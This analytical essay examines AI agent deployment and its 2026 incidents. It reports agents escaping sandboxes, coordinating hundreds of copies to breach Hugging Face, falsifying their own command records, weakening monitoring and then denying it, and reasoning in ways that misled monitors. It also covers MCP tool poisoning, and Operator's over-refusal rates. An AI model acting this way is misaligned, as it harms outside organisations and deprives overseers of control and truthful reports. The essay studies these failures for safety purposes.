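Companies seem to have learned little about criminals from early previews. In November 2025, more than a year after Anthropic launched computer use, OpenAI had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection on a significant scale. That changed with a later attack that spread OpenClaw through Cline, but by then agents were no longer so weak.

The best evidence that public use helped comes from Anthropic, which trains Claude on a library of attacks from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. It adds each new attack that succeeds against a current model. Anthropic hasn't published how many attacks came from each source, so monitoring may have supplied a handful or a large share. When it explained its improved results in November 2025, three months into the pilot, it credited better classifiers, expert testers and training on simulated web pages,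 but not the pilot's users.

Ordinary use can also show how often a safeguard interrupts harmless tasks. Before launch, Operator's monitor wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. At that rate, a task with 50 screens would have about a 15% chance of a needless interruption. Real traffic helps a company reduce these errors, though its own staff and a pilot of 1,000 people could provide much of that traffic.

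Defenders of early release can argue that having products on the market gave companies a reason to spend money on defence, but a planned release gives them the same reason. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of that kind, which it would be unlikely to have done without agents to protect. Anthropic spent about a year improving its Chrome extension before making it generally available, and the prospect of that release was a reason to do the work.

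Judging by the record, early release produced only a small share of what companies learned about prompt injection. The block on Rehberger's attack is the one documented improvement that clearly depended on a public product, and Anthropic's monitoring contributed an unknown amount more. The large measured gains came mostly from automated attackers, professional testers and better classifiers. The companies could probably have learned most of what they learned from wider release by running a small pilot and an open contest, and by rewarding anyone who broke the finished product.

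## Whether lessons from weak agents held for stronger ones

Premise 4, the claim that lessons carry over, has to hold for faults in the agents themselves as well as for attacks by outsiders, such as prompt injection. A weak agent may lack a fault that a strong one has, or may have the fault but be unable to do harm with it. In 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped restrictions and broke into other organisations' systems, mostly during tests. These incidents provide some evidence of how much developers had learned from earlier agents.

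### Why trial and error might stop working

Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asked when this method fails. He reasoned that if it works for advanced AI, people will probably survive without any special effort, because customers complain about visible faults and companies want to repair them. He therefore thought the faults to worry about were those nobody sees in time.

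Repairs can hide faults. Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, which they can do by making the software fail silently. He thinks training a model on human ratings has the same effect, because it removes the faults raters notice and leaves the ones they miss. In one experiment, a neural network learned to hold a hand in front of a ball, so that it looked to observers as if the hand had grasped the ball when it had not.

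Other faults take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm emerged over decades of large-scale use, so a laboratory test would not have revealed it. Wentworth also lists two better-known problems: a sudden jump in ability that leaves no time for a second attempt, and a model that behaves well to deceive its developers.

Wentworth put the chance that trial and error fails for AGI close to 1. A commenter objected that he had treated the method as either working or failing, when it could work to any degree. This objection seems right, and it makes the dispute partly empirical, because the answer depends on how many serious faults developers can still see and repair as models improve.

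Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, that developers can test an AI and learn from mistakes only before it is able to kill everyone. After that, the methods they developed earlier have to work under new conditions on the first attempt. A commenter on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* argued that gradual progress doesn't remove this problem, because developers still have to get from a world where they can learn from failure to one where "failure kills the observer".

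*A non-review* argues that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single threshold beyond which everything is lost. All of that experience comes from systems too weak to kill everyone, so it can't rule out a threshold, but it does help show how many warnings developers might get before they reach one. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists what happens before the first superhuman AI among the questions the book leaves open.

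A company may not have time to fix even the faults it can see. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied to OpenAI's account of a continuous world in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (March 2025). He argued that because AI is improving exponentially, a company that waits for observable effects will respond too late. Suppose the damage an agent could do doubles every four months, and a company needs eight months to notice and repair a fault. By the time the repair is ready, agents can do four times as much damage.

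Mowshowitz still supported iterative deployment for the models of early 2025, provided that companies used it partly "to figure out when to stop". He thought companies could be much bolder with closed deployment than with open deployment, because closed deployment gives them better options if something goes wrong.

### The persistence of a long-running model

The internal model that OpenAI paused in 2026 is a good test of these objections because its main fault, persisting despite restrictions, came from its strength. The model had recently disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős.

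OpenAI reported that one of the model's tasks was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The user told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which asked for results on the public site GitHub, and spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but pausing the model could not undo the leak because other contestants had already seen the method. Several later records built on it.

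Earlier models had given up on the public posting because they couldn't find a way out. If they had also been trying to follow the contest's instructions over the user's, these weaker models already had the same fault, but it looked as if they had only failed to finish the task.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem, and when a scanner blocked it, disguised what it was sending. It was open about this in its comments to the user, so OpenAI could see the fault once it looked. Wentworth expects trial and error to work in this situation.

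After OpenAI added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, it described the failures that still got through as low-severity. In one, the model tried to enter other employees' machines without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop. The command timed out, so the results were minor, but what the model tried to do may not have been.

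OpenAI took the episode as evidence that iterative deployment works. A critic can reply that OpenAI had been selling agents for about eighteen months and was still unprepared. Operator asked users to confirm significant actions one at a time, and many of the controls the new model got around also checked actions individually.

Both readings are partly right. Releasing a little, watching and pausing worked well, but OpenAI had not learned from its public agents what to watch for. The successful trial was also internal, so it supports Mowshowitz's preference for closed deployment more than it supports public previews.

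### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI published its account of that model on 20 July 2026. The same day, it linked its own agents to a break-in at Hugging Face.

The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to extract hidden data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They exploited unknown flaws in OpenAI's internal software to contact one another and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's servers.

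Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board in under a week. About 700 joined the attack, and their written reasoning shows that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. Some agents refused to take part.

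Many agents had already worked out the correct answer to their task by cheating. They expected an automated scorer to check how they had found the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

Wijk and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records. Other copies of that model had joined the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the copy they used had misled them.

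Cotra wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the typical cheating incident known six months earlier involved a single agent altering a test or opening an answer file. The warning signs were somewhat better than this suggests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that in May METR had published 44 cases of agents at four companies acting against their users' intentions, some of which involved escaping restrictions or hiding what they had done. Nobody seems to have anticipated hundreds of agents doing this together.

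OpenAI also had a warning. Agents began leaving messages for one another on 12 May, and one of its teams noticed some of this activity later that month. The people who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant it was. They rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests, and the agents set up a new message board. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

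OpenAI failed to act on a fault that was visible for about eight weeks, whereas Wentworth had worried about faults that stay hidden. Learning from failures requires an organisation to pass on what its staff see, and public previews don't seem to have given OpenAI much practice at this. The company called the incident a "warning shot", wrote clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern, and paused some of its training. At the end of August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

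### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases, and Anthropic later found a fourth. In all four, an outside partner had built a hacking exercise and Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

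| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems when it couldn't reach its target | Treated them as part of the exercise, but tried eight times to abandon the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Identified the company as real and continued |
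| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed | Concluded that everything was simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually stopped |

In July, Anthropic judged the first three cases closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. It cautiously noted that only the newest model had stopped, which was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

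Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of this. Its researchers had replayed the moment when the newest model stopped, and it stopped again only about one time in twenty. They had also given Mythos 5 clearer evidence that the internet was real. This made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It regretted relying so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

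A British case also makes it hard to blame every incident on accidental internet access. The government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes the institute's finding that the agent invented several people to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code.

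Anthropic had seen milder forms of recklessness and self-serving reasoning in earlier models, and had described both publicly. But its checks before release did not reveal how severe they were in Mythos 5. The company had never run a test using a hacking exercise that mixed realistic and artificial clues and had no permitted solution.

Feedback from users may even have led Anthropic to make a worse choice. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version without this training scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it because customers would probably agree. Anthropic now considers leaving out the training a mistake. Wentworth had warned about this kind of error, in which developers improve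 what they can easily measure at the expense of something they can't.

### Which lessons carried over

The best evidence for premise 4 is that safeguards built for customers would have worked on the models that caused these incidents. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Anthropic estimated that Claude Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked its three main cases, and that a safeguard in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. Both companies had switched off such protections, or never applied them, to measure what the models could do.

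These tests were run after the fact, and OpenAI had improved its monitor using what it learned from the incident. Fable 5's classifiers also date from 2026, so their success is weak evidence that lessons from 2024 still held.

Weak systems had also taught developers what kinds of failure to expect. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack partly to reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. Its example was a program from about a decade earlier that kept collecting the same targets in a boat-racing game and never finished the course. Anthropic likewise found no new kind of misalignment in its four cases. But although both companies knew that models cheat, they didn't know how far a strong model would go to do it.

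Developers could not keep relying on their agents' weakness. Operator was rated low for autonomy partly because it had trouble copying long random strings. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent recovered 14 working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with other agents. OpenAI's tests had also treated each agent as a separate worker, and lessons from a product that helps one user at a time would have done little to correct that.

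Reading an agent's reasoning remained useful, but was less reliable than it had seemed. OpenAI found that a monitor reading its agents' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written claims that everything was simulated led the monitor to conclude that no harm was occurring. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed it only what happened, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

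A clean public record also turned out to be weaker evidence of safety than it looked. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 acting against its developers' wishes was very low. METR said its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems that January, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August. That version was not the one on sale and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, but the late discovery still shows that a lack of known incidents is weak evidence unless people have searched for them thoroughly.

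It isn't yet clear whether the lessons of 2026 will last any longer. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they described the situation as fake in their reasoning, which it was, so Anthropic doesn't know how they would behave if the target were real. This is a small version of the problem Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which developers can't safely test models under the conditions that matter.

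There is a similar doubt about OpenAI's new monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported in October that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had then denied it.

Later investigations may also be harder than the one into the Hugging Face attack, because those agents were not trying hard to deceive human investigators. Some of them falsified records of their own commands, which affected about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, but the examples found were small and obvious, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer. Cotra thinks that later agents could hide what they did better, and that developers may not get another warning this clear. After the failures of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could at least stop their models, study the records and try again.

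## How the restrictions set at launch were loosened

Anthropic and OpenAI limited what their first agents could do and who could use them. By December 2026 they had relaxed many of these limits. Whether this confirms the critics' fears depends on why the companies relaxed them.

### The limits at launch

OpenAI blocked Operator from some websites and trained it to refuse high-stakes tasks such as banking transactions. In OpenAI's tests, Operator refused 94% of these tasks and asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. Users had to take over the browser to enter passwords or card details. On sensitive sites such as email, a feature called watch mode paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. Willison noticed that OpenAI had also instructed Operator to refuse tasks involving gambling, weapons and song lyrics. Only American subscribers paying $200 a month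 could use Operator.

OpenAI had deliberately made the first version of Operator very cautious. On one standard test, it refused 45% of the requests it should have accepted, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, so some loosening would have been an improvement.

Anthropic offered computer use only to developers and steered Claude away from social media and government websites. Its coding agent, Claude Code, required the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file.

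### What became of each limit

OpenAI kept Operator's confirmations, banking refusals and watch mode when it gave the agent a stronger model in May 2025. Two months later it moved Operator's abilities into ChatGPT agent, which could also run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes watch mode, restricted network access and disabled memory as launch measures that the company might revisit. By September 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn this agent too, and its *ChatGPT agent* help page directs users to ChatGPT Work. In November the company added ChatGPT Wallet, a way for agents to pay for things, according to *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes.

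Anthropic reached consumers through its Chrome extension and then through Cowork, an agent for office work that edits files in folders the user chooses. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the company launched it for Max subscribers in January and extended it to the Pro, Team and Enterprise plans later that month. In March, Anthropic let Claude operate subscribers' own desktops, a feature introduced in *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026).

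| Limit at launch | Position by late 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: only $200-a-month subscribers in the United States | ChatGPT agent reached every paid plan in every country OpenAI serves before the company withdrew it | Loosened |
| Operator: blocked websites | ChatGPT agent kept a blocklist, and organisations could ask OpenAI to block more sites | Stayed |
| Operator: refusal of banking tasks | ChatGPT agent was still trained to refuse account transfers | Stayed |
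| Operator: confirmation before significant actions | ChatGPT agent kept it, and Wallet requires biometric approval, such as a face scan, for each purchase | Stayed; tightened for Wallet purchases |
| Operator: users enter their own card details | Wallet lets an agent pay with a saved card, for American Pro subscribers only | Loosened |
| Operator: watch mode on sensitive sites | ChatGPT agent kept it, and the Atlas browser's agent pauses on financial sites unless the user is watching | Stayed |
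| Anthropic: computer use for developers only | All paying customers can use the Chrome extension, and Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers can use desktop control | Loosened |
| Anthropic: steering away from social media and government sites | Limits on social media remained in September 2025; the 2026 guidance for desktop control focuses on trading and sensitive data | Partly stayed; later position unclear |
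| Claude Code: user approves each action | A classifier makes most of these decisions by default | Loosened |

The limits that lasted mostly concern money and private data, but ChatGPT agent's refusals became less reliable. In the same test of high-stakes financial tasks, it refused 89%, compared with 92% for the original Operator and 98% for the version with the stronger model. OpenAI opened the agent to $20 subscribers on the day it published these results, so wider access did not depend on better refusals. The agent did better at asking for confirmation, and in OpenAI's tests it always asked before completing a financial transaction.

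A company can also keep a limit in one product and release another without it. When OpenAI launched the agent in Atlas, it could not run code, download files or use other applications on the computer, and OpenAI still listed those limits in mid-2026. But by then OpenAI had let its coding agent, Codex, operate a Mac, as reported in MacRumors' *OpenAI Codex Update Adds Computer Use, Image Generation, and Memory on Mac* (2026). Users in the European Union and Britain had to wait for that feature.

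Anthropic's approach to isolation changed in a similar way. In September 2025 it still advised developers to run computer use in a virtual machine or container. In *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Anthropic warns that desktop control has no sandbox. Instead, Claude asks before using each application, and Anthropic blocks trading and cryptocurrency apps by default. Users can assign a task from their phone and leave the computer running, which is the opposite of what watch mode requires.

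Desktop control was still in beta in November 2026, and Anthropic had not opened it to Team or Enterprise customers. The company said it was sharing the feature early because such capabilities improve with real use. It still gave this reason months after its models had outscored the students on OSWorld, so its case for early release no longer depended on agents being weak.

### How users supervise Claude Code

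Anthropic's February 2026 study of tool calls also examined how people supervise Claude Code. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and compare new users with experienced ones.

Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concluded that experienced users still supervised Claude, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber also thought the findings were more nuanced than "nobody reviews anything".

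The comparison has a selection problem. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start, and people who disliked the tool had probably stopped using it.

The rise in interruptions is also weaker evidence of careful supervision than it seems. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Many interruptions therefore helped get the work done rather than prevent harm. If experienced users' turns were also twice as long, their 9% rate would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute than new users' 5%. Claude also provided some of the oversight itself, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask for clarification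 more often than people interrupted it.

### The deployment overhang

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and many of the new ones had simpler tasks.

The growth was steady, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic took this as evidence of a deployment overhang, since better models alone would have produced jumps. It also cited its own staff's use of Claude Code, where the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025 while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

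These findings support the idea that early release closes the gap gradually, since users gave Claude more autonomy over several months. They don't show that it would be safe to give Claude the autonomy that users still withhold. Anthropic compared Claude's longest turns with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warned that the two measures differ. Few people would leave an agent unsupervised on tasks of that length, since the agent fails half of them.

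Anthropic also advised governments not to require human approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. A month later, it introduced a replacement for those approvals in its own product.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code users who tired of permission prompts could either set up a sandbox, which takes work to maintain, or turn the prompts off with a setting called "dangerously skip permissions". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users were approving 93% of prompts. The company attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying attention to them.

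In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve an action:

1. Claude can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project folder, where the user can check the changes later.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It first makes a quick decision, and Anthropic tells it to block if in doubt.
3. If the first decision is to block, the classifier reasons through the action more carefully and makes a final decision.
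4. If it still blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's commands, but not Claude's explanations or the files and web pages Claude has read. This makes it harder for Claude, or a hostile web page, to manipulate the classifier into approving something. The classifier has to assess both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. For instance, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise Claude to delete the copies of the code on a shared server.

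On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user.

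In March, Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had turned the prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. On 14 August, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). In October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps on those plans. *Choose a permission mode*, from Anthropic's December documentation, lists auto mode as the starting mode for terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code.

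Other companies have made similar changes. Codex has a mode called Auto-review, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses a classifier that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. Cursor's version interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats.

### Anthropic's evidence for the new default

By August, users were approving 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show that people had stopped checking, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they were reading at least some of what it showed them.

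A controlled study provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on a prepared coding project. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and 110 got past both the testers and auto mode.

Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so even fresh testers approved about five in six.

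The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real developers. They knew somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them either more alert or more confident that nothing bad could happen. The test also favoured the classifier. In March its usual mistake was misjudging what the user had agreed to, but this study used plainly dangerous commands that nobody had requested. Developers know what they meant to authorise, so they may do better than the classifier on ambiguous cases.

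Still, real developers would match auto mode only if they caught dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did. At the study's rates, people let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did, so auto mode could reduce total harm even if people gave their agents several times as much work.

Anthropic's figures from real use are much weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety system had flagged for review, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The rates across all sessions depend on how often the system flags each kind. If it flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, auto mode's advantage would disappear, with serious harm in 7.2 of every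 100,000 auto mode sessions and 6.3 of every 100,000 manual ones.

Users had also chosen which mode to work in. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so users who follow that advice will use manual approval where an error would count as serious. The manual sessions could then look worse because the work was riskier. The sessions all came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm.

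Anthropic designed or commissioned all of this research, and it benefits if customers adopt auto mode. Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it proposed about 25% more code changes, though keen users may have been more productive anyway. Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, found faults in the classifier by attacking it with artificial examples of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's fixes reduced the share the classifier missed from 12% to 7%. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, no prompt injection succeeded against Claude in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without it, so the test provides little evidence about what auto mode adds.

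### Whether evidence or habit came first

Anthropic can argue that it lifted the approval requirement because the evidence justified it. It tested auto mode for months and used it on its own work. In one case, the classifier stopped Claude from shutting down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. The limits that survived are also evidence that companies don't simply remove whatever users dislike. Watch mode is a nuisance, but OpenAI kept it on sensitive sites for as long as it offered ChatGPT agent.

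Critics can reply that the restrictions were loosened only after users had stopped checking. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because approval prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely.

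Both accounts of Claude Code seem largely right. The main evidence for auto mode is that people supervise badly, so that habit is part of the justification. In March Anthropic compared the classifier with careful review and conceded that the classifier might be worse. In August it compared the classifier with what typical users did, which was a much easier standard to beat. As in Vaughan's normalization of deviance, the standard moved towards existing practice. But Anthropic replaced a failing check with one that had done far better in a direct test, whereas NASA relied on a run of good luck.

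The case for OpenAI's changes is harder to assess. ChatGPT agent was better than both versions of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions on web pages, but worse than the later version at refusing risky financial tasks. Those results don't explain why it was ready for many more users.

The approval prompts may never have protected people much, since testers approved most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session. If so, removing the prompts reduced safety less than it appeared to. Public use showed how often people click "approve", but Anthropic could have run the study with paid testers before releasing Claude Code to anyone.

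Planting harmless versions of dangerous prompts in developers' own projects would give better evidence. If new users catch most of them and experienced users catch few, people stopped checking as they got used to the agent. If both groups catch few, the safeguard was weak from the start.

Anthropic could also randomly assign willing new users to manual approval or auto mode, then count serious errors per task across all their sessions. That would remove the effects of self-selection and flagging. It would not show why a company loosened a limit, which depends on what the company would have done if the results had been bad. A company could settle that by publishing the error rate at which it would restore the limit, then restoring it when a new model exceeded that rate.

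## Whether early protocols and interfaces became fixed

A company can quickly change the limits on its own agent, but not a standard that thousands of other developers have built on. If the first standards for agents were poor and nobody could replace them, early release would have made later risks worse, as critics who reject premise 5 fear.

### How an inferior standard can win

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In the model, chance events can give one technology an early lead, which attracts more adopters and widens the lead. The economy can become locked in to a technology that is not the most efficient, and ordinary taxes and subsidies may not shift it.

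Suppose a protocol's value to a new user is its quality plus 0.1 for every tool that already supports it. Protocol A has a quality of 10 and protocol B has a quality of 20. If both had the same number of tools, everyone would choose B. But once A is more than 100 tools ahead, each new user does better with A and adds to its lead. When A is 500 tools ahead, B would need a quality above 60 to attract anyone. Nobody would then gain by switching to B alone, even though everyone might gain by switching together.

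Quality is fixed in this example, but people can rewrite a protocol. Maintainers can therefore correct the faults of a locked-in protocol, provided they can get their repairs adopted.

### The spread of MCP

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, a month after it launched computer use. MCP is a standard way to connect models to tools and data, so an agent can query a calendar or a database without clicking through screens. As more tools support MCP, it becomes more useful to AI application developers, and their adoption gives toolmakers more reason to support it.

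Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents pass work to one another. It complements MCP more than it competes with it. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) found that published security research on such protocols had mostly covered MCP and Agent2Agent. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, notes that researchers have found similar injection risks in both. The surveys of working servers discussed below cover only MCP, so they can't show whether Agent2Agent's early choices have become fixed.

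In July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure above 400 million, four times the number at the start of the year, and counted over 950 servers in Claude's own directory. Downloads overstate the number of developers, because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly, but no rival protocol appears to have nearly as many.

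In late 2025, Anthropic gave up sole control of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) by donating it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to the project's blog index, *21 posts tagged mcp*. Shared governance probably strengthened the lock-in, since competitors could adopt MCP without depending on Anthropic. It also prevents any single company from withdrawing the protocol.

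### Where a tool call relies on trust

MCP involves three pieces of software. The host is the AI application that the user sees, the server is a program that offers tools, and the client is a connector inside the host that talks to one server. *MCPGuard* (2026) and Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, describe how they work together:

1. The user adds a server to the host, trusting whoever runs it.
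2. The client asks the server for a list of its tools. Each tool has a description in ordinary language, and the model treats these descriptions as trustworthy. A malicious server can hide instructions in them, an attack known as tool poisoning.
3. The model chooses a tool and fills in its inputs, and the client sends the request. The server then acts with whatever access it has, which may include the user's accounts.
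4. The server returns a result, which the host may add to the text the model is reading. That result can contain text written by strangers.

*Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) identifies MCP's central flaw as mixing data and instructions in one channel, which developers of individual servers cannot correct. But the same weakness underlies prompt injection in general, so a later protocol would have had it too.

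Some protection can come from the software around the model. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into a restricted program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that outside text can't silently change the commands. The Forum also warns that MCP's security depends on how carefully developers implement it.

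A second criticism is that MCP has no built-in way to check whether a tool has changed since the user approved it, as *MCP-38* (2026) points out. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 servers, found that half of those with more than one version had changed what they advertised, two in five silently. Silent changes tripled the odds of a serious security finding. It recommends that the registry keep versions of tool definitions so that clients can see what has changed. This could be added to MCP without requiring anyone to abandon the protocol.

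*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) argues that such weaknesses are architectural, so fixing individual servers won't remove them. It proposes that servers prove what they are entitled to do, using certificates from a group of recognised authorities, but concedes that the coordination this requires might be hard.

### Repairs to authentication

Authentication gives the best test of whether MCP could be corrected, because the first version left it out. MCP began as a way to connect programs on one computer, where a login mattered less. The maintainers later adopted OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person give one program limited access to an account without handing over the password. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, trace the changes up to November 2025:

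| Revision | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authentication requirement for remote servers |
| March 2025 | OAuth becomes the framework for logging in over the web; servers are advised to let new applications register automatically |
| June 2025 | Clients must request access for a named server, so that a malicious server can't obtain credentials meant for another |
| November 2025 | Applications should publish a description of themselves instead; automatic registration stays as a fallback |
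| July 2026 | Clients must check which service issued a login response; automatic registration is formally deprecated but still works |

The specification improved quickly, but many servers did not. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live servers, of which 40.55% let anyone use their tools, 29% relied on fixed keys and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

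Zhou and colleagues also found at least one flaw in all 119 OAuth servers they could test fully, and 96.6% had flaws in automatic registration, such as accepting a new client's details without proper checks. The sample included only servers that offered automatic registration and left out 316 with strict corporate access controls, so OAuth servers in general may be safer.

Padilla tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% had no OAuth. This is higher than the roughly 70% implied by Zhou and colleagues' figures, perhaps because servers without a login are easier to test. Of the servers found in one scan, 41.6% had disappeared three days later, so the servers without OAuth are unlikely to be mostly left over from 2024. Developers were still setting up servers without OAuth more than a year after the specification had described it.

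Servers could run without a login because, as Padilla notes, OAuth is optional. The decision to make it optional does seem to have become hard to reverse. If the maintainers made a login compulsory, they would cut off about two in five of the servers that Zhou and colleagues counted, including some that offer only public information and don't need one.

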